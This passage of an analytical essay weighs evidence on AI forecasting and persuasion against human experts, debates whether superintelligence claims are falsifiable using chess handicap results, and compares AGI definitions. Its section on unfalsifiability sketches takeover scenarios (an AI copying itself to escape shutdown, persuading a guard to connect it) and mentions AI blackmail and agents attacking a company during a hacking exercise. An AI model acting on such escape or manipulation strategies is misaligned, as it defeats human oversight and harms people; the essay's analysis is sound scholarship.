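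Even then, the acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities needed to optimise AI from the broader abilities needed for most economically valuable work, and the first could improve rapidly without the second doing so.

Better estimates depend on data that mostly stays inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research budgets are split between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures to regulators and outside auditors.

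## How far can AI surpass trained humans at forecasting and persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far exceeds people at chess, but they think few real-world mental tasks leave so much room above the human level. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

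Chess programs win by examining far more positions than a person can, so a person teamed with one can hardly do better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that forecasting is different because its computational structure is relatively straightforward. In their view, a trained team with simple tools can get almost all the accuracy that the data allow. Most of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves.

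### How much room does a forecaster have?

Researchers often grade forecasts of yes-or-no questions with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

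Suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and nobody can expect to do better without more information. A forecaster who says 0.6 can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

where p is the true probability and f is the forecast. The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own. Here the first is 0.21 and the second only 0.01, so skill has little room to show on one question.

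Telling two good forecasters apart also takes many questions. In this example, the worse forecaster scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is three times in ten. Both forecasters would need to answer about 340 such questions before the expected gap between their average scores was twice its standard error.

The irreducible error shrinks if a forecaster learns more. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, and a local newspaper reports which. Someone who reads it can expect to score (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17 instead of 0.21. That improvement is four times as large as the one from correcting a forecast of 0.6 to 0.7. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the irreducible error isn't fixed, and say that better polling, for example, leads to better forecasts.

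The claim that the best human forecasters are close to the limit of accuracy is hard to check from their scores alone, because we see whether an event happened but never its true probability. If AI did clearly better with the same information, we would know that people had not been close to the limit. If AI only matched them, they might be at the limit, or AI might not have improved enough yet.

### AI against superforecasters

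The best human forecasters are the "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock first identified by tracking the accuracy of many people's predictions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. A program generates some of the questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and these more often require judgement about one-off events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters still led every model in October 2025, with a difficulty-adjusted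 Brier score of 0.081. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of such comparisons, gives 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, a gap of this size would mean that the model's were typically off by about 14 percentage points.

By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system was from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. The figure for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind was about 15 per cent. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above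 the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

Even parity is uncertain, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different questions. The Institute adjusts for this statistically, but says the adjustment grows less reliable over time. This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, and it is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from access to data, and that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

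The human score on market questions is also based on far too few questions to detect a small difference in skill. According to *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench's scoring, the superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions, which count as much towards their overall score as their 521 questions of the other type. The Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should make the comparison much more direct.

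### Two Metaculus contests

The forecasting website Metaculus ran a contest closer to the one Narayanan and Kapoor described, because people and machines answered the same questions and the people worked as a team. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site answered 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus combined their forecasts and compared the result with the combined forecasts of ten AI systems, chosen for their performance on other questions.

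Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots scored an average of −1.25 against the professionals, where 0 would be a tie. The score compares the probabilities each side gave to the actual outcome. A score of −1.25 corresponds to the bots giving the actual outcome 59 per cent whenever the professionals gave it 60. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20, which corresponds to 49 per cent against 60.

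The professionals won, but the margin could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The bots did better on numerical questions, while the professionals did better on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the kinds elections usually produce. Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to rely on.

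The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament open to people and machines. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

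The human opponents were whoever chose to enter, not necessarily the world's best, and they had only $5,000 in prize money to share. At least some probably used AI, because human forecasters already rely on it for research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, says top human forecasters do too and compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Nobody has reported how much AI help the human entrants had, so the Cup doesn't show how people would do with only simple tools.

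The Cup's scoring probably helped the AI systems too. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, which rewards updating a forecast as soon as news breaks. The spring Cup had only about fifty questions, and people took the top two places. With so few questions, one AI win is weak evidence that AI is more accurate than the best people, though its repeated high placings are stronger evidence.

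### What the results say about the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people. The results so far are compatible with that, since AI has roughly caught up with them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says the prediction is already being falsified, but its evidence is that the gap between AI and superforecasters is shrinking, which we would also expect if both were approaching the same limit.

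Alexander, of the AI Futures Project, considers the question open. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), he says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others without finding a decisive refutation. He judged the best bots slightly better than people at forecasting finance and slightly worse at everything else. If AI forecasting levels off near the best humans, he says, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, but if it keeps improving far beyond human level, we should expect the same in other skills. He thinks we will have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

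The first half of that inference seems too strong. Forecasting accuracy could level off because elections and wars depend partly on chance, and weather forecasts already become useless about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. A limit like this would be weak evidence about whether a machine could prove theorems or design drugs far better than we can. It also wouldn't rule out superintelligence, since Bostrom's definition allows humans to keep up in a few domains.

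AI also has advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes. Telling the Future describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one task and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels in another. A human team could in principle find the same documents but in practice would run out of time, so speed matters more in forecasting than the comparison with chess suggests.

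However, AI is still weaker on some types of question, including conditional questions about how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments often need this kind of forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute still think AI trails top superforecasters on conditional questions.

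### Does human ability include the tools?

In 2025, Alexander argued on the AI Futures Project's blog that there was no evolutionary pressure to perfect human abilities, including forecasting, since our ancestors on the African savanna gained nothing from the most accurate possible forecasts. He agrees that some error is irreducible, but he argues that the supposed limit on accuracy keeps rising. Someone writing in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters, someone in 2010 individual superforecasters, and someone in 2020 teams of superforecasters working without software.

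Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that biology limits human ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reply to Alexander that they wouldn't expect a time traveller from the savanna to predict elections. In their view, people have become better forecasters because they have better data, training and tools, some of which may come from AI. They therefore see improving human performance as part of their thesis, not as evidence against it.

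This answers the argument about evolution but only part of the argument about history. Tools did produce much of the progress since 1980. But at each date a well-informed observer could have wrongly thought that the best people of the day were close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason to think today's teams are different. Their reason is that forecasting requires little computation, which is plausible for combining polls but less so for reading every relevant document in every language.

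Another problem with their reply is that if human ability includes the use of AI, every improvement in AI also improves human ability. A person who can consult the best AI forecaster can always match it by copying its answer. No forecasting result could therefore count against the claim that AI can't be more intelligent than people using AI, which *AI Is Not Normal Technology* describes as roughly true "by construction".

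Their forecasting prediction is not empty in this way, because it mentions only "simple automated tools". A system that runs several language models and reads hundreds of web pages is surely not simple. A fair test would give a team of superforecasters the data and software that count as simple today, keep those tools fixed, and compare the team with the best AI on several hundred new questions. Genewein and colleagues likewise fix the technology available to the experts in their definition of superintelligence.

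The broader comparison is also informative if we ask what the people add. If a human team with AI gets a Brier score of 0.08 and the AI alone gets 0.10, the people are contributing, since lower scores are better. If both get 0.08, the people could leave without any loss of accuracy, even though the AI hasn't beaten the team. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves apply this standard to chess. Former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play together, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* estimates that the human partner became useless around 2013.

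### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of AI against skilled persuaders, run by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typed messages to a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

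The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The "elite debaters" had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Some later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

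| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. The researchers also estimated each person's ability to persuade in the first two experiments, and none of these estimates exceeded the AI average.

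Nearly all of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it could write. It replied with an average of 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. Conditions with more claims shifted opinions more, for both human and AI persuaders.

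This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that few activities besides chess reward speed so much. But the experiment denied the human persuaders some simple tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A debater with a library of prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap. The persuaders also worked alone, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize teams. Nobody could take in 294 words of speech in a second, so the AI might lose much of its advantage in a spoken conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues leave speech and face-to-face persuasion to future research.

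Most of the effect also faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

### Does giving to charity test the prediction?

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each of 2,888 participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could give to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision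 to donate.

A donation costs the giver money, so it tests the prediction better than a change of opinion does. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a similar test, in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often donate voluntarily, so success is weak evidence that AI could persuade them to do something dangerous. The objection is stronger when the sum is £1. Many people would say afterwards that they were glad to have helped a children's charity, so they wouldn't clearly have acted against their own interest.

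The experiment therefore doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded, but it counts against their reason for making it. They supposed that people are already close to the limit in persuasion, yet the AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professionals did. Irreducible error is also much less precisely defined for persuasion than for forecasting. We can calculate a forecast's best possible expected score if we know the true probability, but nobody has a similar formula for the largest number of people that any message could persuade.

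Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people resist much harder when a request would hurt them, so an AI's advantage in raising pennies for charity would vanish in those cases. That may be right, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold when the stakes are higher. But they also found that participants could hardly tell which partners were making false claims, and that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Victims of fraud usually believe they are acting in their own interest, so an AI that can quickly make many plausible false claims might not need to overcome much resistance.

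*AI Is Not Normal Technology* offers more serious examples, including people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These people acted against their own interests, but the cases can't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a skilled human manipulator would have done less harm. To settle the question by experiment, researchers would have to try to persuade people to harm themselves, which no ethics committee should allow. Researchers could still raise the stakes safely. For instance, they could test whether an AI or a trained salesperson is better at persuading people to put the researchers' money into a clearly worse investment, then pay everyone the full amount afterwards.

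## Is superintelligence an unfalsifiable assumption of omnipotence?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a claim about AI ability that could have turned out false, since the debaters might have been more persuasive than the AI. Critics say that many arguments about superintelligence can't be tested this way, because they describe a machine that wins whatever its opponents do.

### The charge

The complaint is about arguments like this one. Someone asks why people couldn't switch off a dangerous AI, and is told that it would already have copied itself elsewhere. They suggest keeping it off the internet, and are told that it would persuade a guard to connect it. They suggest guards who never speak to it, and are told that a superintelligence would find a way we can't imagine. The first two answers depend on facts about computers and people that someone could check. Someone could give the last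 answer to any objection, so no evidence could count against it.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) gave a well-known version of this objection in a talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He says that believers imagine building something with "all the attributes of God", and he calls AI risk string theory for programmers, because it is fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He says nobody knows whether the smartest possible mind is twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, but he doubts that such a lead would achieve as much as people assume. His examples are that Stephen Hawking could have studied cats for his whole career without being able to talk one into its carrier, and that when Australian soldiers with machine guns went after emus in the 1930s, the birds scattered and survived.

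These examples refute omnipotence but little else. Most owners do get their cats to the vet, using their hands and closed doors as well as their intelligence. Hawking would have trouble with the cat because he lacked the physical means, and an equally intelligent person who had them would manage.

The computer scientist Cal Newport questions how superintelligence would be built, rather than what it could do. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build it, and that AI companies avoid the problem by claiming that their models will work it out. He calls this a "rhetorical crutch" for discussing science fiction without technical details. The companies' claim has the same form as the argument about the guards, with the machine itself supplying the missing step. Newport's complaint is fair when someone merely appeals to self-improvement,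 but it is less fair to Cunningham and colleagues, who named a threshold for self-sustaining progress and estimated that AI research hasn't reached it yet.

In a 2017 essay, since updated in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the idea of superintelligence "deistic" because it assumes that omniscience, or something people couldn't distinguish from it, is possible. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other organism in every environment, which we can define but not build. But Bostrom's definition doesn't require a machine to know everything or to beat every specialist. One reader replied that the trade-offs Hoel describes haven't stopped humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

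The latest version of this objection is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers no testable theory, and they compare its method to theology. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about the systems before them. They are especially critical of the book's claim that friendly behaviour is little evidence of an AI's motives, since developers trained it to seem friendly. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everyone.

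The charge goes slightly too far. The book's online appendix cites bad behaviour by existing AI systems, such as blackmail, as evidence that AI has "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is typically human, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better. If they are right, the two theories predict different things about present systems, so the "alien drives" theory can be tested and has failed a test.

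Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case on power. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI could kill us and a time after, when any attempt would succeed. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long continuum between a powerless agent and one that can take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the planet. If AI systems also pass through that range, people can observe what they do along the way.

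A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because there are good reasons to expect the worrying behaviour only in very capable systems. That could explain why early evidence is missing, but it can't replace that evidence. The optimistic forecast that people will be able to control AI at any level of ability is also untested.

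### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky dealt with a general form of the problem in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He can't predict the moves of the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, or tell them from those of a lesser grandmaster. But he can believe that Kasparov is the better player, because he can predict the outcome of the game without predicting any of the steps. Kasparov will probably win, and if he keeps losing, the belief was false. It is therefore sensible to say that a chess champion will find a way to win, even if you can't say what it is.

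Commenting on a LessWrong rerun of the essay, a reader objected that coins work the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will come up heads, and a coin isn't intelligent. This is a good point, and it also shows that such predictions depend on what we already know. We trust the prediction about the coin because we know that each toss is fair, and the one about Kasparov because he has a long record of beating strong players at the same game under the same rules.

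Chess ratings turn such records into numbers. An amateur rated 1,100 who plays the program Stockfish, rated about 3,549, faces odds of roughly 1.3 million to one. There is no comparable record of contests between humanity and an AI. The AI safety communicator Robert Miles still compares fighting an AGI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, although chess gives both players the same pieces. He says there is no point in discussing the details, since you can't expect to beat a superior opponent.

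### How large a handicap can skill overcome?

Hoel objects that a superintelligence would start with far fewer resources than humanity. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he supposes that a machine is a hundred times smarter than humans at everything we do, and has it play chess with only a king and pawns. Even a weak player would beat it by trading pieces. In the computer strategy game StarCraft, he thinks, great human players would consistently beat it with a 30-second head start. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, which a lone agent has to win against all of humanity, and compares it to starting StarCraft with one unit when the opponent's bases already cover the map. He says believers think the AI would win because they picture it as the hero of a television series like *Doctor Who*, whose writers make sure there is always a clever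 way out.

Hoel is clearly right that some positions have no winning path. It is hard to tell which ones, but chess players have gathered a lot of evidence about this by playing "at odds", where the stronger side starts with fewer pieces.

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur with a rating of about 1,100 reports playing Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen. Stockfish won about half the games without its two bishops, and nearly all of about fifty games without a rook. The extra queen helped him more because he could trade off the other pieces until it decided the game, whereas an extra rook sits in the corner during the opening. He concluded that a human with enough resources can beat a far better player. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*,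 also gives a missing queen as an example of a disadvantage that superhuman skill can't overcome.

This turned out to depend on the program. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it has little reason to set traps for a weak player, and its developers didn't train it to play without a queen. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, for handicapped games against imitations of human players. Nobody seems sure whether the training on odd positions or the focus on human mistakes helped more. But the results are very different:

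| Leela gives up | Human's thinking time | Human rating for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2767 (Lichess) |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 2860 (Lichess) |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | About 2900 (FIDE) |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | About 2400 (FIDE) |
| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | About 2600 (FIDE) |

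The first figure comes from Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the programs on his home computers, so he isn't a neutral observer. Ratings on the website Lichess are higher than those of the chess federation FIDE. In the queen-for-knight games, a Lichess rating of 2860 corresponded to a FIDE blitz rating of 2582, about the level of a strong grandmaster. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried to win a $300 prize by beating Leela over 30 games at those odds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, succeeded, by 20 to 14.

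Such online results probably overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who win easily move on to harder odds while the losers keep trying, and that people copy Leela's speed and play too fast. A match in Jerusalem in November 2025 avoided most of these problems. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the players had real boards, prize money and 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed in up to a dozen games at once. In 31 games without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, and all five who beat it played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

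So the amateur was right about the principle but wrong about the queen. Stockfish and Leela are both far better than any human at normal chess, but without a queen, Stockfish loses to an 1,100-rated amateur while Leela is a match for masters. Nobody could have predicted this from their results at normal chess. A track record supports predictions about similar contests, but removing a queen changes the game enough to make those predictions unreliable.

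Handicaps matter however good a chess program is. When Leela played without a rook, giving its human opponents 90 minutes instead of three lowered its rating by about 600 points. When it started without its bishops and knights, a person who had played only about 15 normal games in their life beat it within about nine attempts.

Hoel's argument therefore depends on the size of the AI's handicap, which his StarCraft comparison assumes is enormous. One of his readers thought it more likely that people would hand over their decisions to AI voluntarily, in which case the AI would start with most of the map. In Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, skill is the capability and the pieces are the power. Hoel also says that humanity would win "no matter how intelligent that lone entity was". This is the argument about the guards in reverse, since no discovery about an AI's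 abilities could count against it.

### Is the world enough like chess?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks chess is a misleading guide to what an AI could do in the real world. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he points out that chess is deterministic and both players can see the whole board, so a program can look many moves ahead. Outside chess, people have to act on limited information. If China wanted an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan, the AI would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, how good their morale is and whether Americans would support intervention. It can't deduce those things from first principles, and China can't hold practice invasions to find out.

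A reader, Isaac King, replied that the world also follows fixed rules, namely physics, and that chess is already too big to search completely. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead ten moves by each side requires examining more than 10³⁰ sequences. Programs win by judging which moves are worth examining, as people do. King adds that the program AlphaStar plays StarCraft better than almost all humans, even though the game hides much of the map from players.

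Lee accepts some of this, but says learning by self-play works in chess because the practice games are real games. A program that designs rockets in a simulator is solving an easier problem than the real one, because the simulator's programmers can't include faults they don't know about. The driverless-car company Waymo had driven 20 billion simulated miles by 2021. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still had trouble following a police officer's directions. King answers that engineers already build new skyscrapers without watching several prototypes collapse, because they have good models based on past data. An AI could use the same data, and it could still need some tests and outpace people, as long as it needed fewer than they do.

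King is right that hidden information doesn't cancel an advantage in skill. Taiwan's secrets would handicap a human general just as much as an AI. But Lee's point does reduce how often the better side wins. Suppose that luck and unknowable facts decide half of all contests, and skill decides the rest. Then even a perfect player wins only 75 per cent of the time. That player would win most of nine such contests about 95 per cent of the time, but a plan that required winning three in a row would succeed only 42 per cent of the time. It is therefore much safer to predict that a superintelligence would win a long series of contests than that it would succeed in a single complicated plot.

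### What makes a claim testable?

Most defenders of the concept don't claim omnipotence. Genewein and colleagues accept that physics and mathematics would limit any superintelligence. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* agrees with the title but sees "ample headroom above humans". *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish beats every human player even though it misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand.

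People can legitimately appeal to superintelligence when they name both the ability and the obstacle. For example, if a machine finds security holes better than any human expert, then the experts' failure to find a hole in the system confining it is weak evidence that there isn't one. People can also reasonably argue for caution because a superintelligence *could* find an unforeseen way out, just as a bank assumes that burglars may know more about locks than it does. The appeal becomes empty when they claim that it *would* find a way out and their only support is the word "superintelligence". One of Lee's readers compared talk of superintelligence to stories about wizards, which suggests a check. If "a wizard would find a way" explains just as much, the word "superintelligence" adds nothing to the argument.

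Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts "P(doom)", the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his sums. A claim about a future machine can't have records yet, but it can say what would count as failure. The chess results suggest that it has to specify four things:

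- **The task.** Leela's strength at normal chess told nobody how well it would play without a queen.
- **The opponent.** The same missing queen can be hopeless against one player and trivial against another.
- **The resources on each side.** These include thinking time, which was worth about 600 points in the games without a rook.
- **The date.** Without one, a failed prediction can always become "not yet".

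Someone could predict that by the end of 2027, Leela without a rook will score at least half the points in 100 games against players rated above 2500 who have 90 minutes each. That prediction is testable and might well turn out wrong. By contrast, "Leela can overcome large handicaps" is too vague to test, and "Leela can overcome any handicap" is false.

A claim that an AI could take over the world doesn't fit into this form directly, but some of its parts do. The argument about the guards assumes that an AI could talk people into things and break into computers. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a form of persuasion. Something like a test of hacking happened by accident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a hacking exercise. Newport blames reckless experiments and poor containment, an explanation that concerns the resources the agents had. An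 AI that could do each part separately might still fail to combine them against people who were fighting back, so success at the parts would only raise the probability that it could take over.

Critics' claims should be falsifiable too. Newport says that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", but he doesn't name one or give a date, so it is hard to say what AI could do next year that would prove him wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is much easier to test because it names the task and the opponents, but it gives no date and doesn't define which tools count as simple.

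## Do definitions by tasks make the concept coherent?

A prediction about chess programs becomes testable once it specifies the task, the opponent and the resources on each side. Some writers define AGI and superintelligence in the same way, leaving out "intelligence" and specifying which tasks a system does better than which humans.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) takes this approach. When he calls a system more intelligent than humans, he means only that it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he tells readers who dislike the word "intelligent" to substitute the list. He agrees that intelligence in this sense has many dimensions, but says that houses also differ in many ways and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

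*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind position paper, reviews nine definitions of AGI and concludes that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. This excludes definitions that require consciousness, because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine.

One objection is that a system can do a task without having the ability the task was meant to test. In an essay on their site AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that language models are mediocre at chess at best, but that one with internet access could download a chess program and beat everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by testing narrow mental abilities one at a time. Winning with a downloaded program would reveal little about how the model reasons, but it would count if we only want to know whether the system can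 beat people.

### Four choices

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and under what conditions. A definition should also say by how much the system must win. The main definitions make these choices very differently:

| Definition | Tasks | Human opponent | Tools and time | Margin |
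|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not stated | Any |
| Advanced capability (Carlsmith) | Some set of tasks that bring power today | The best humans | Not stated | Any |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most non-physical tasks | The median skilled adult | Not stated | None, a tie is enough |
| Superhuman AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most non-physical tasks | Every individual | Not stated | Any |
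| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | Not stated | Large |
| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years, 2010 technology | Reliably better and about ten times faster |

Economic value is useful in a definition because people already measure it. However, Morris and colleagues object that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as making art or understanding emotions, may have no clear price. Systems with very different abilities could also meet the requirement of beating people at "most" tasks. If there are 100 equally valuable tasks and two systems each beat people at 60 of them, both would be AGI under the charter, even though they might have only 20 of those tasks in common.

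Other writers choose tasks for their strategic importance. Bostrom's book lists six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Carlsmith's list is similar, with scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. He requires a system to beat the best humans at some set of such tasks, which may be much less than superintelligence. He set the bar this low to include any system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously.

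A strategic list is easier to test because it is short, but it depends on the state of the world. For example, hacking brings more power when computers run the banks and the electricity grid. Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise for this reason. He says he has never heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts one exists.

The choice of human comparison group can matter as much as the choice of tasks. Suppose one adult in a hundred can read Latin. A program that knows a dozen Latin words would beat the median adult at translating Virgil, but would lose to almost everyone who had studied the language. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd defends this choice by pointing out that employers don't hire people at random for most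 jobs.

Morris and colleagues use this comparison to define levels. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems perform at least as well as 50, 90 and 99 per cent of skilled adults. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a system at the top level, "superhuman", outperforms 100 per cent of humans. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging in general ability but competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays.

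The competent level is higher than it sounds, because even a competent AGI would have greater breadth than any individual. No person is as good as the median surgeon at planning operations, the median lawyer at drafting contracts and the median composer at writing music, and a competent AGI would do all this and far more. The superhuman level is lower than Bostrom's superintelligence in one respect, because it requires no particular margin. A system slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify, though it might lose to two people working together.

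### The human baseline moves

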